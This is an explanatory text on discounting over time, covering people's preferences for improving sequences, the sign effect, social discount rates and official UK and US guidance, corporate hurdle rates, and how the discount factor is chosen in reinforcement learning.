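The psychologist George Loewenstein and the economist Drazen Prelec (1993) asked people who they would rather visit first if they were seeing an abrasive aunt one weekend and friends another. Most preferred to see the aunt first. Someone who only discounted later pleasures and pains would see the friends first and put off the aunt.

Loewenstein and Prelec proposed that people value a sequence partly for how much it improves and how evenly it spreads the good outcomes. *Cumulative Weighing of Time in Intertemporal Tradeoffs* (Scholten, Read and Sanborn, 2016) explains how to calculate the improvement score. The sequence (100, 200, 300) has running totals of 100, 300 and 600, while an even split of the same amount has running totals of 200, 400 and 600. The rising sequence is behind by 100 twice, so its improvement score is 200. A person who likes improvement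 adds value to the sequence in proportion to this score. This breaks Koopmans' condition of non-complementarity, because the value of an outcome depends on what came before it.

The evidence that people prefer improving sequences is weaker for money. People in an early study preferred rising wages to falling ones, perhaps because they expect wages to rise. But in two experiments with real payments and no stated source for the money, 80% and 62% preferred a falling sequence to a rising one with the same total. Frederick and Loewenstein (2008), in *Conflicting motives in evaluations of sequences*, found no preference for improvement when they asked people to allocate or price rewards instead of choosing between sequences. One question offered $2,000 now and $1,000 in a year, or $1,000 now and an amount in a year that people had to fill in. Almost nobody filled in less than $2,000, and the average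 was above $2,000, so on average people wanted compensation for accepting the rising sequence.

Scholten, Read and Sanborn also asked people to choose between $1,000 in two years and two payments of $500, one after a year and one after three. The split payment has the higher present value at every positive discount rate, because subtracting the single payment from it leaves (500, −1,000, 500), which is worth 500r² in year three at an annual rate r. Yet 71% of 429 Americans and 79% of 321 Britons chose the single payment. Colleagues and students who also chose it said they would have the full amount sooner. Hyperbolic discounting doesn't explain the choice, since it also favours the split payment. A person with a two-year horizon would prefer the single payment, but Scholten, Read and Sanborn think that people weigh the total against the time it takes to accumulate.

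### Mixing gains and losses

Marc Scholten and Daniel Read (2014) found that a small extra gain can make an option less popular, and a small extra loss can make one more popular. When they offered people £75 today or £100 in a year, a large majority preferred the £75. When the £75 came with another £5 in a year, only a minority chose it, although it was now strictly better. More people chose the £100 when they also had to pay £5 today, although this made the option worse. Similarly, more people chose to pay £75 today if they also had to pay £5 in a year.

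Scholten and Read's explanation was that people like improvement. Paying £5 and then receiving £100 is a rising sequence, while receiving £75 and then £5 is a falling one. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2017), in *Better is worse, worse is better*, tested this explanation with about 600 Chinese students by adding sums that made a sequence better and rising, or worse and falling. The rising sequences became less popular, although a liking for improvement should have made them more popular.

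| Original choice, in yuan | Added sum | Share choosing the changed option |
|---|---|---|
| Receive 200 in week 26 or 300 in week 52 | Receive 5 in week 25, with the 200 | fell from 82% to 48.5% |
| The same | Pay 5 in week 53, with the 300 | rose from 18% to 30% |
| Pay 200 in week 26 or 300 in week 52 | Receive 5 in week 53, with the 300 | fell from 43.9% to 32% |
| The same | Pay 5 in week 25, with the 200 | rose from 56.1% to 70.7% |

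The first result is by far the strongest. The second was only just statistically significant, and the third was not. Each student saw one version of the choice, so the experiment shows that groups answered differently, but it doesn't show how many individuals would contradict themselves.

Jiang and colleagues suspect that any extra sum draws attention to the money and away from the delay. This would lead people to choose the larger receipt and the smaller payment, as they did in all four cases, but the experiment did not test the idea directly. In Scholten, Read and Sanborn's account, the extra £5 makes the £75 less appealing because the person now has to wait a year for the full amount. This explanation doesn't obviously fit the first row of the table, where the extra 5 yuan arrives a week before the 200 and delays nothing.

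The attention explanation also fits an earlier experiment with streams that end in a loss. Participants chose between gaining 220 yuan in three weeks and 270 yuan in five. When the researchers added a sixth-week loss of 21 yuan to the first option and 27 yuan to the second, more people chose the second, even though the change made it worse relative to the first. Scholten, Read and Sanborn see a common pattern in the few studies of mixed sequences: mixing gains and losses makes people more patient.

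These experiments show the direction in which choices shift but don't measure how much people value a mixed stream of gains and losses. Estle and colleagues measured this using hypothetical packages that combined an immediate loss with a delayed gain. In one experiment, 40 students considered packages with a net gain, such as paying $60 now and receiving $80 later. In another, 39 students considered packages with a net loss, such as paying $100 now and receiving $80 later. The delayed gains were $80, $1,200 or $20,000, and the delays ranged from one month to ten years.

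Estle and colleagues first measured what each delayed gain was worth alone. For example, $80 in a month was worth about $69 now. If people simply add up discounted values, a package of paying $60 now and receiving $80 in a month should be worth about $9. This rule predicted the general pattern well. But when the package was a net loss, people discounted the gain less steeply than they discounted the same gain alone, whatever its size. When the package was a net gain, discounting did not differ for the two larger amounts, and whether it differed for the smallest depended on the statistical test.

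People seem to discount a delayed $80 less when it partly makes up for a loss. They may judge the loss and gain together as a single gain or loss, and discount it accordingly. If so, we can't predict how they will value a mixed stream by measuring how they discount gains and losses separately. The evidence is thin, though, since the loss always came first and was always a quarter larger or smaller than the gain. Estle and colleagues did not test the reverse order, with the gain first and the loss later, as with the steroid injection for tennis elbow.

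Recent work has taught us more about single outcomes than about mixtures of gains and losses. For example, *Time and amount attributes exert distinct neural influences on gain and loss* (2026) measured how people discount gains and losses of ¥1,000 over delays of up to 25 years, but it tested gains and losses in separate choices.

### Separate accounts or a net sum

Suppose an agent multiplies gains by 0.7 for each period of delay and losses by 0.9. If an offer would bring a gain of 10 and a loss of 10 in the next period, the agent can value them separately and get 7 − 9 = −2, or net them first and get 0. If the loss is 8 instead, the agent would reject the offer when it values them separately (7 − 7.2 = −0.2) but accept it when it nets them first (2 × 0.7 = 1.4).

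The agent's plans can also change. One period ahead, it plans to refuse the package. When the package arrives, the gain of 10 and the loss of 8 are both immediate and together worth +2, even in separate accounts, so the agent accepts it. Pitis's agent, which has different discount factors for work and play, changes its plans in much the same way.

The agent's choice also begins to depend on what it would receive anyway. In every row below, acting instead of refraining changes the payoffs by +4, −29, +62 and −40. The agent adds up the payoffs within each period, applies the factor for gains or losses to the net amount, and compares the totals for the two options.

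| Refraining brings, per period | Acting brings | Value of acting minus value of refraining | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 44, 11, 102, 0 | +0.36 | accept |
| 10 | 14, −19, 72, −30 | −15.02 | refuse |
| 0 | 4, −29, 62, −40 | −20.88 | refuse |
| −62 | −58, −91, 0, −102 | −1.04 | refuse |

The agent behaves like an ordinary discounter with γ = 0.7 in the first row, where no payoff is negative, and like one with γ = 0.9 in the last row, where no payoff is positive. In the rows between, it values acting far less than either of those discounters would. An agent with the sign effect therefore can't decide from the difference stream alone, because it also needs to know what counts as zero. A person who thinks of a salary as normal may choose differently from one who counts it as a gain.

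### From behaviour to advice

These experiments are evidence about how people choose, mostly with small or hypothetical sums. Comparisons of real and hypothetical gains have found no difference in discount rates, but the same check is hard to run on losses because researchers can't easily take money from participants months later.

Even perfect evidence about behaviour would not show how anyone ought to choose. People's answers change with a study's wording and method, so they can't all be good guides to what is best for the same person. Many people do not regard their choices as mistakes, which is some reason to take those choices seriously. However, each of Jiang's students saw only one version of the choice, so none had to explain why an extra 5 yuan should make an option worse.

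Letting dread influence a choice is much easier to defend than turning down £75 today because it comes with another £5. Dread is unpleasant in itself, so an adviser should count it in the reward stream as a negative reward during the wait.

The sign effect can be reasonable when gains are less certain than losses, as with the berries that crows may eat first. Netting a gain against a loss before discounting would then be a mistake. But if an equal gain and loss both depend on the same event, such as a contract going ahead, they cancel whether or not it happens, so the agent should net them first.

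## How are discount rates chosen for public and business decisions?

A government that appraises railways, hospitals and flood defences needs a discount rate, or a schedule of rates, that all its officials can use. Economists derive it in two ways. The social opportunity cost rate is the return that the money would have earned in private hands. The social time preference rate is the extra amount that society would need later to make up for giving up some consumption now.

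The return people require for waiting would equal the return on investment if everyone could borrow and lend at one interest rate and nobody paid tax on the returns, because people would save until the return just made up for waiting. Suppose instead that an investment earns 10% and the state takes 40% of the return. Savers get 6% and decide how much to save on that basis, but society loses the full 10% when a public project displaces the investment. The economist William Baumol concluded in 1968 that no single discount rate could match both the return savers receive and the return society loses.

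*Social Discount Rate Dilemmas in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Szekeres, 2026) illustrates the gap with a simulated economy of 58 people who pay a 40% tax on interest and dividends. When the government borrows 1,000, these people invest about 941 less in shares that earn 10% on average, so the opportunity cost rate is 9.5%. The same people trade consumption this year against consumption next year at only 2.6%. Tax doesn't explain all of this difference, because part of the return on the shares is a reward for bearing risk.

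### The Ramsey formula

The usual formula for the time preference rate comes from Ramsey's 1928 article, the same one that called discounting later enjoyments indefensible. Suppose a planner adds up everyone's utility over time and gives utility at time t a weight of e^(−ρt). An extra unit of consumption adds c^(−η) to the utility of someone who already consumes c. If consumption per person grows at a rate g, an extra unit at time t adds only e^(−ηgt) times as much utility as an extra unit now. Its total weight is therefore

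e^(−ρt) × e^(−ηgt) = e^(−(ρ + ηg)t),

which is exponential discounting at the rate r = ρ + ηg. The three terms are:

- ρ, the rate at which the planner discounts utility itself. It includes pure time preference and, in many versions, the yearly risk of a catastrophe.
- η, the elasticity of marginal utility, which measures how fast an extra unit loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra unit. If η is 2, it cuts the value to a quarter.
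- g, the expected yearly growth of consumption per person.

A planner with no pure time preference will still discount if people are getting richer. If people are getting poorer, the growth rate g is negative and the discount rate can be negative too.

The choice of η has consequences outside discounting. Freeman and Groom (2026) point out in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, their independent report for the UK Treasury, that with η = 1.25 an extra pound is worth about 2.4 times as much to someone with half the income. With η = 2 it is worth four times as much. Anyone who chooses a high η to discount the gains of a richer future should also favour large transfers from rich to poor today.

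Szekeres objects that the formula is circular. People look at the interest rate when they decide how much to save, so the growth of their consumption is a result of that rate and can't be used to calculate it. This is a good objection to using the formula to predict market interest rates. But a planner who only wants to decide how much a richer generation's gains should count can use a growth forecast whatever causes the growth, and Szekeres accepts that the formula may serve this purpose.

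### Stern and Nordhaus

The best-known dispute over discount rates is about climate change. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the UK government called for large and early cuts in emissions, while William Nordhaus favoured a more gradual start. Szekeres gives the values each used. The growth rate for Nordhaus is the one his other figures imply.

| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | 0.1% | 1.5% |
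| η | 1 | 2 |
| g | 1.3% | 2% |
| Discount rate r | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| Value today of a loss of 1 million in 100 years | 249,000 | 4,700 |

At Stern's rate, it is worth paying about 53 times as much to prevent the loss. Pure time preference, ρ, accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two rates. If Stern had changed only η, from 1 to 2, his rate would have been 2.7% and preventing the loss would have been worth about 70,000.

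Stern chose ρ on ethical grounds, whereas Nordhaus chose his values to match market returns. Dietz and Matei call these the prescriptive and descriptive approaches. The best argument for the descriptive approach is that if investments earn 5.5%, 4,700 invested today will grow to 1 million in a century, so spending 249,000 to prevent the loss would waste money that could have done more for the same people. However, as with any postponed harm, this argument holds only if someone sets the money aside and money can make up for the damage. Market returns also reflect only the preferences of people alive to save.

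### If nobody knows the right rate

Martin Weitzman argued in 1998 that uncertainty about the discount rate is a reason to use a lower one for the distant future. Suppose the true rate is either 1% or 7% for ever, with equal probability. Weitzman averages the two discount factors and finds the constant rate that would give the same average. Christian Gollier pointed out in 2004 that we could equally well average the amounts an investment of 1 would grow to.

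| | 10 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Value today of 1, at a rate of 1% | 0.905 | 0.370 |
| Value today of 1, at a rate of 7% | 0.508 | 0.001 |
| Average | 0.707 | 0.185 |
| Equivalent constant rate (Weitzman) | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| Average amount to which 1 grows | 1.54 | 435 |
| Equivalent constant rate (Gollier) | 4.4% | 6.3% |

Weitzman's rate falls because, after a century, nearly all of the average comes from the 1% case. Sozou's agent, which doesn't know its hazard rate, discounts the distant future less steeply for the same reason. Gollier's rate rises because nearly all the growth comes from the 7% case.

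In the Weitzman–Gollier puzzle, the choice between two discounting methods can reverse a decision. Suppose a project costs 1 today and is certain to pay 100 in a century. Weitzman's method values that payment at 18.5 today, so the agent should accept the project. The agent should refuse it under Gollier's method, because investing the 1 elsewhere would bring 435 on average rather than 100.

Gollier and Weitzman answered the puzzle together in 2010 by showing that their calculations make different assumptions about how useful money is. Weitzman's assumes that a unit of money today is equally useful whichever interest rate is true, and Gollier's assumes the same of a unit in a century. The two assumptions can't both hold if people adjust their saving to the interest rate. At 7%, people save until 1 unit today is worth as much to them as 868 units in a century, and at 1%, until it is worth as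 much as 2.7 units in a century.

Suppose a unit today is equally useful in both cases. The outside investment then brings either 868 units worth 1/868 each or 2.7 units worth 1/2.7 each, so its value is 1 either way. The certain 100 is worth about 0.1 in the 7% case and 37 in the 1% case, or 18.5 on average. The agent should therefore accept, whichever date it uses for the comparison. If a unit today is more useful in one case, that case needs more weight, but the equivalent rate still falls towards the lowest possible one.

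Szekeres rejects this conclusion. He defines present value as the amount that would grow, on average, to the promised sum, and calls Weitzman's method a fallacy because the average of 1/x is not 1 divided by the average of x. He is right about the arithmetic, but it doesn't determine which average to use. His definition suits an investor who cares only about the expected amount of money a century from now. A government should also care how much people will need the money, which favours Weitzman's answer. Freeman and Groom call the theory of declining rates robust.

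It is less certain how far the rate should fall, because the argument depends on high or low rates persisting. If each year's rate were drawn independently from 1% and 7%, the equivalent rate would be about 4% at every horizon. Freeman and Groom found too little persistence in British consumption growth from 1830 to 2025 for the rate to decline much. Only the possibility of long periods of unusually low growth made a large difference, and the rate in their model then fell by 0.75 percentage points over 100 years.

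### What experts recommend

For *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje surveyed over 200 experts on the long-term social discount rate. The median recommendation was 2%. More than three quarters were comfortable with that figure, and over 90% found some rate between 1% and 3% acceptable. Most recommended a different rate from the one the simple Ramsey formula gave with their own values for its terms, so they must have considered other factors. The same researchers later surveyed philosophers, and reported in 2023 that philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths, but for different reasons.

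Freeman and Groom also ran a survey for their 2026 review. Respondents strongly supported declining rates, and many expected consumption growth to fall from 1.5% to 1% a year over the next century. The experts in these surveys disagree less than Stern and Nordhaus did. The surveys are weaker evidence about what the rate ought to be, because that is partly an ethical question and the median of a set of ethical opinions doesn't justify any of them.

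### Official rates in 2026

The Green Book is the UK government's manual for judging public spending. In February 2026, HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) set the standard rate at 3.5% after inflation, using the Ramsey formula:

0.5% pure time preference + 1% catastrophic risk + 1 × 2% growth = 3.5%.

The rate falls to 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% for years 76 to 125. Officials discount effects on health and life at a lower rate, starting at 1.5%, because an extra year of life doesn't lose value as people get richer. For projects lasting more than 50 years, they must repeat the calculation without pure time preference.

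This schedule is not time consistent. An official in 2026 discounts between 2066 and 2067 at 3%, but an official making an appraisal in 2060 will use 3.5% for the same two years. The rate declines because future growth is uncertain. Officials will know more about growth by 2060, but the schedule will start again at 3.5% whatever they have learned.

Freeman and Groom recommended a standard rate of 3%. They reduced expected growth to 1.5%, raised η to 1.25, and subtracted 0.5 percentage points because the chance of an economic disaster makes safe future income more valuable. This gives 0.5 + 1.25 × 1.5 − 0.5, or about 1.9%. They rounded this to 2% after comparing it with bond yields, their survey and other countries' guidance, then added 1 percentage point because most projects bring the greatest benefits when people are already well off. They recommended 1.5% for projects that bring their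 benefits in a crisis, such as pandemic preparations. They also recommended replacing the special health rate with a money value of health that rises each year, which has much the same effect.

Parashuraman reported for Reuters on 4 September 2026 that the Treasury would cut its standard discount rate from 3.5% to 3%. The University of York (2026), where Freeman works, says the Treasury has made the cut.

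The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gives discount rates for regulations in Circular A-4 and for federal programmes in Circular A-94. Under the 2003 version of A-4, agencies use both a 7% rate for investment and a 3% rate for consumption, as EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* explains. The 2023 revision dropped the 7% rate and set a default of 2%, which, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, fell gradually to 1.1% for distant effects. OMB's *Default Social Rate of Time Preference Estimates* (2023) scheduled the first update for 2026, but OMB rescinded the revision in early 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records.

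OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) likewise revoked the 2023 text of that circular and brought back the 1992 text, which has a base rate of 7% for public investment. OMB (2026) also lists much lower rates, from 1.1% for three years to 2.0% for 30 years, but only for questions such as whether to lease or buy a building. In those cases the agency has already decided what it wants and is comparing ways to pay for it, so the relevant rate is the government's borrowing rate.

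| Guidance | Discount rate | Value today of a benefit of 1 million in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| US regulations, 2003 version (in force) | 7% | 33,900 |
| | 3% | 228,100 |
| US regulations, 2023 version (rescinded) | 2% | 371,500 |
| UK, February 2026 | 3.5%, then 3% after 30 years | 197,300 |
| UK, as Freeman and Groom recommend | 3%, then 2.5% after 30 years | 251,400 |

A US agency can thus report two values for the same benefit, one nearly seven times the other. OIRA, the office that reviews regulations, uses only the 7% rate when it records costs under EO 14192, a 2025 executive order on deregulation. In an example from its *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, a continuing cost of $200 million counts as $187 million if it begins in 2025 and $163 million if it begins in 2027.

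### Projects that end with a large bill

Governments often present a lower discount rate as good for long-term projects, which is true when the costs come first and the benefits later. But a nuclear plant or a mine may also have large costs at the end, and a lower rate gives these more weight. Suppose a nuclear plant costs 1,000 to build, earns 90 a year for 40 years, and costs 6,000 to clean up in year 60. The clean-up cost is set high to make the effect easy to see.

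| Discount rate | Value of earnings | Value of clean-up cost | Value of project | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,955 | 3,303 | −1,348 | refuse |
| 2% | 2,462 | 1,829 | −367 | refuse |
| 3.5% | 1,922 | 762 | +160 | accept |
| 7% | 1,200 | 104 | +96 | accept |
| 10% | 880 | 20 | −140 | refuse |

The plant has two internal rates of return, about 2.8% and 8.2%, and is worth building only at discount rates between them. Raising the discount rate from 2% to 7% halves the present value of the earnings but cuts the present value of the clean-up cost by 94%, so the plant looks better at the higher rate. If the clean-up cost only 600, the plant would be worth more at 2% than at 7%, as with an ordinary investment.

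This plant is worth +48 with the UK's discount rates of February 2026 and −90 with those that Freeman and Groom recommend for the UK, because their lower rates after year 30 increase the weight of the clean-up more than that of the earnings. They don't want officials to judge such projects from a schedule of rates alone. For nuclear decommissioning, they recommend a separate analysis of how the project affects people's welfare over time, partly because small errors in the rate compound over such long periods.

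Part of the trouble comes from using one rate for both earnings and clean-up. Freeman and Groom's 3% includes 1% for the risk that benefits will be lowest when people are poorest. If the clean-up will cost the same whether the economy does well or badly, this adjustment doesn't apply, and the rate for the clean-up should be 2%. The bill of 6,000 then has a present value of 1,829 instead of 1,018.

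A government could also make the plant's owner pay for the clean-up in advance. If a safe fund earns 2% after inflation, the owner would have to put in 1,829 at the start. The plant would then not be worth building at any discount rate of 2% or more.

### Using two rates at once

Szekeres proposes using both the opportunity cost rate and the time preference rate. His method keeps a running balance of a project's costs and benefits. While the balance is negative, it grows at the opportunity cost rate, like a debt. Once the benefits pay off this debt, the balance grows at the time preference rate. The project's value is the final balance, discounted to the start at the time preference rate.

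He applies this to a 1979 plan for a copper mine at Cerro Colorado in Panama, using an opportunity cost rate of 8% and a time preference rate of 2%. The mine would take until year 21 to pay off its capital. It is worth $366 million under ordinary discounting at 8%, $2,616 million under ordinary discounting at 2%, and $1,484 million under the two-rate method. These figures don't include clean-up costs.

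The method is attractive because the project has to pay for the investment it displaces, while its later benefits aren't discounted at 8% a year. But it assumes that every benefit goes towards repaying the capital until none is left to repay. This fits a copper mine, which sells its output, better than it fits cleaner air or a free road, whose benefits people mostly consume rather than reinvest. The assumption greatly affects the result. For an investment of 1 that yields 0.07 a year for ever, with rates of 5% and 2%, Szekeres's method gives a value of 2.05. An older method by Stephen Marglin, which assumes that nobody ever repays the capital, gives 1.

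Szekeres also claims that the time preference rate does not affect whether a project is worth doing. The nuclear plant is a counterexample. With an opportunity cost rate of 7%, the plant pays off its capital in year 23 and then builds up a surplus. That surplus is enough to pay for the clean-up in year 60 if it grows at 5%, but not if it grows at 4%.

The method can't value an option by its difference stream either. With rates of 8% and 2%, it rejects an offer to receive 100 now and repay 110 in two years. But someone who is already investing 100 now to get 120 in two years would gain by also taking the offer. Together, the two cost nothing now and leave 10 in two years. This can't happen with ordinary present values, because they add up.

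The dilemma may also be smaller than Szekeres thinks. Freeman and Groom argue that people commonly overstate the gap between the two rates. In June 2026, British government bonds with terms of 10 to 40 years yielded about 2% after inflation, close to their estimate of 1.9% from the Ramsey formula. The remaining gap comes mainly from how much each method adds for risk. For an average public project, Freeman and Groom estimate this addition at 1.9 percentage points from market returns and 0.5 from the welfare model. On this view, the gap between 8% and 2% is largely the difference between a risky return and a safe one.

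### Hurdle rates in business

A hurdle rate is the lowest expected return at which a firm will approve a project. Firms usually start from their cost of capital, which is the average return their lenders and shareholders require, weighted by how much of the money each group provides. Suppose a safe investment earns 2% after inflation, and shares in general earn 5 percentage points more. If a firm's shares tend to move 1.2 times as much as the market, its shareholders require 2 + 1.2 × 5 = 8%. If borrowing costs 4% after tax and provides 40% of the money, the cost of capital is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.4%. A project that is riskier than the firm's usual business needs a higher rate.

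Many firms then set the hurdle well above this figure. James Poterba and Lawrence Summers surveyed large American companies and reported in 1995 that the average hurdle rate was 12.2% after inflation. The Cerro Colorado mine, with an internal rate of return of 10.3%, passed at 8% but would have failed at 12.2%. A firm may have good reasons for a high hurdle, such as a shortage of managers to run new projects or the chance of a better project next year. Some firms also use it to correct for optimistic forecasts by the people who propose projects. If a project ends with a clean-up, the higher rate partly undoes this correction by shrinking the present value of the clean-up bill. At 12%, the nuclear plant's final bill of 6,000 counts as less than 7 today. A firm that wants to correct for optimism in such a project would do better to lower the forecast earnings directly.

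## How is the discount factor chosen in reinforcement learning?

In *Delayed Geometric Discounts*, Jarboui and Akakzia (2022) describe a U-shaped maze in which an agent can earn +1 at a goal in the bottom arm or +0.9 at a decoy in the upper arm. Crossing one corridor gives a reward of −1. An agent maximising long-run reward would always head for the goal, but an exponential discounter with γ = 0.99 prefers the decoy from many starting points.

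Suppose the agent stays at whichever place it chooses and collects the reward there at every later step. If the goal is d steps further away than the decoy, the agent compares 0.99^d with 0.9. Even without the penalty, it chooses the decoy when the goal is 11 or more steps further away. With γ = 0.999, it would travel up to 105 extra steps to reach the goal. But if each place gave its reward only once, an agent that had to cross the corridor would receive a total of 1 − 1 = 0 by going to the goal, so choosing the decoy would not be a mistake.

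### Weights that rise before they fall

Raising γ would solve the problem in principle, but learning often becomes unstable as γ approaches 1. Jarboui and Akakzia instead use weights that rise with delay before they fall. In the simplest case, a reward t periods away has weight (t + 1)γ^t. With γ = 0.99, this weight is highest at a delay of about 99 periods, where a reward counts 37 times as much as an immediate one. More generally, the peak is at roughly D/(1 − γ) periods, where D is a delay parameter equal to 1 in this example and 0 for ordinary discounting.

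With γ = 0.7 and D = 1, an agent values the reward stream (+4, −29, +62, −40) at 4 − 40.6 + 91.14 − 54.88 = −0.34 and refuses it. An agent that discounts ordinarily with the same γ values the stream at +0.36 and accepts it.

These weights don't fall at a constant percentage rate, so an agent that restarts them at every step won't keep to its plans. With γ = 0.99, such an agent would always put off a single reward that it could take at any time. Jarboui and Akakzia propose two methods to deal with this. One looks for the best policy that uses the same rule at every step. The other keeps the weights from the starting point for a fixed number of steps, then switches to ordinary discounting because the remaining weights are nearly exponential by then.

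In small mazes, the single-rule method beat ordinary discounting when D was about 3, but became unreliable when D was above 6 or 7. The other method still worked with D = 15. The single-rule method with a small delay also learned faster than a standard algorithm on five simulated robots.

A longer delay can partly replace a higher γ. In a corridor of 2,000 states with the decoy at one end and the goal at the other, an agent with ordinary discounting that starts beside the decoy needs γ above about 0.99995, an effective horizon of about 19,000 steps, to walk to the goal, even ignoring the penalty in the middle. With a longer delay, a lower γ was enough, but learning failed when both were too high.

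### Part of the goal or a setting?

Whether the agent in the maze makes a mistake depends on why its designer chose γ = 0.99. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) distinguishes problems that already involve discounting from problems to which the designer adds it. A problem already involves discounting if later rewards really are worth less or if the process may stop at random. Otherwise, the designer adds γ to keep the sum of rewards finite and make learning easier. *Reward Tweaking* (Tessler and Mannor, 2020) points out that researchers traditionally treated γ as part of the problem but later began adjusting it like any other setting, which can change the task the agent learns.

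Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of breaking down at each step, so that γ = 0.99 describes a real risk. If an engineer raises γ to 0.999 because the robot then scores better in a simulation without breakdowns, the real robot will give up rewards now for later ones that it will probably not survive to collect. An engineer who makes the opposite mistake, lowering γ to make learning stable and then judging the agent by its discounted score, would not notice that the agent had taken an early reward at the expense of a better outcome later.

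A designer can avoid both mistakes by using one discount factor to train the agent and another to judge it. Firms also use discounting for a purpose other than weighing time when they raise their hurdle rate to correct for optimistic forecasts, and they too can lose track of the rate they care about.

### When one discount factor is not enough

If γ is part of the goal, the designer might need more than one value of γ. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) gives an example in which an agent walks along a cliff forever on a high, middle or low path. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb up. The designer assigns a value to each plan. The last column shows the values an agent with γ = 0.9 would calculate if its rewards fitted the first five rows.

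| Plan | Designer's value | Value with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay low for ever | 100 | 100 |
| Start in the middle, jump down at once | 80 | 80 |
| Start in the middle, walk one step, then jump down | 70 | 70 |
| Start high, jump down twice at once | 70 | 70 |
| Start high, walk one step, then jump down twice | 60 | 60 |
| Stay in the middle for ever | 0 | −20 |
| Stay high for ever | 50 | −30 |

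An extra step in the middle lowers the value of a plan from 80 to 70, so its reward must be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2, and an endless series of such steps is worth −20. Similarly, the reward for a step on the high path must be 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3, so staying there forever is worth −30. The agent would therefore stay in the middle, although the designer prefers the high path. Changing γ and recalculating the rewards doesn't help, because staying in the middle is worth exactly 10 more at every constant γ below 1.

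All seven values fit if the discount factor γ can differ between steps. Staying high has a reward of 25 and a discount factor of 0.5, staying in the middle has a reward of 0 and a factor of 0.875, and all other steps keep a factor of 0.9.

Pitis showed that the designer's values satisfy seven axioms of rational choice, four of which are standard axioms of expected utility. The other three require the agent to be indifferent between policies that lead to the same behaviour, to rank later plans the same way before and after it takes an action, and to give changes in a plan an importance that shrinks towards zero the further in the future they occur.

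The condition on ranking later plans does most of the work. If an agent ranks those plans, and all gambles over them, the same way before and after an action, its two sets of values can differ only in their zero point and their unit. The value of taking the action and then following a plan is therefore

R + Γ × (value of the plan),

where the reward R and the discount factor Γ may depend on the state and the action. Γ can even exceed 1 for some steps if later rewards still count for less in the long run. For example, if staying high had a factor of 1.5 but the agent slipped off the path half the time, each further step there would have only 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of the expected weight of the step before.

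If a goal satisfies the axioms and has a best policy, some set of rewards with a constant γ still makes that policy best. In the cliff example, an agent that starts high should jump down twice right away, with or without a constant γ. But the constant γ puts some worse plans in the wrong order, which matters if the agent never learns the best plan.

The cliff example proves that a rational goal can require a variable discount factor, but it doesn't show how many real goals do. A more familiar reason to vary the factor is that the risk of stopping can depend on what the agent does. A robot near a cliff edge needs a lower factor than one on flat ground, and Dewanto and Gallagher note that a single γ may misrepresent such a risk. A designer with several goals may also need several factors, as in Pitis's example of an agent choosing between work and play.

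### Finding γ from preferences

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) ask when pursuing a goal is the same as maximising a sum of rewards. They start from a designer's ranking of histories (finite sequences of observations and actions) and of gambles over them. Besides the axioms of expected utility, they require that adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which may depend on the step.

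A designer can find γ without assigning a number to any history. Suppose history A is better than history B, and consider two gambles:

- A after an extra step with probability 2/3, or B without the step with probability 1/3.
- B after the extra step with probability 2/3, or A without the step with probability 1/3.

The first gamble gives twice the chance of getting A, but only after the extra step. A designer who is indifferent between the gambles has γ = 1/2 for that step. If the designer is indifferent when all the probabilities are 1/2, γ is 1, and it doesn't matter which history comes later.

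On this account, the designer's goal determines both γ and the choice between discounted, total and average reward. But some goals can't be represented by a reward based on the latest step alone. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the designer strongly dislikes variation in the total, the agent should choose 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, so its choice depends on a past reward. The designer can fix this by including the past reward in the current state.

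Few designers could answer enough of these questions to determine γ precisely, and small errors matter when γ is close to 1. As Pitis points out, raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of receiving a constant reward forever by over 10%.

### Why a lower factor can give a better policy

An agent sometimes learns a better policy with a lower γ than the one its designer uses to judge it. *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor* (Petrik and Scherrer, 2008) reports an example from Tetris, where the natural γ is 1 because every line counts equally, whenever a player clears it. A program that learned approximate values for game positions cleared about 4,000 lines per game with γ = 1. With γ between 0.84 and 0.88, it cleared just over 20,000, although its effective horizon was only six to eight moves.

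Petrik and Scherrer divide the agent's loss into two parts and give an upper limit for each. The discount error is the loss from planning with too low a discount factor, even with exact values. The approximation error is the loss from using inexact values. Lowering the training factor raises the discount error but usually reduces the approximation error, because an agent that looks less far ahead accumulates fewer mistakes. In the following example, the true γ is 0.9, rewards lie between 0 and 10, and each round of learning can misjudge a value by up to 1% of the largest possible value.

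| Factor used in training | Limit on discount error | Limit on approximation error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 1 | 81 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| 0.85 | 33 | 50 | 84 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 180 | 180 |

The sum is lowest near 0.8, but Petrik and Scherrer acknowledge that the limits are too loose to explain the Tetris result. In this example, no policy can be worth more than 100, so none can lose 180. They think the sparse rewards in Tetris also matter. A player can clear a line only about once every 2.5 moves, while approximation errors arise at every move, so a lower factor reduces the errors more than it distorts the rewards.

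Limited data can have the same effect. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Nan Jiang and colleagues (2015) studied agents that estimate how the world works from little experience and then plan with that estimate. A lower γ reduces the number of policies that could come out best, so the agent is less likely to choose one that only fits chance patterns in its data. This is a form of regularisation, which means restricting what a program can learn so that it doesn't fit noise.

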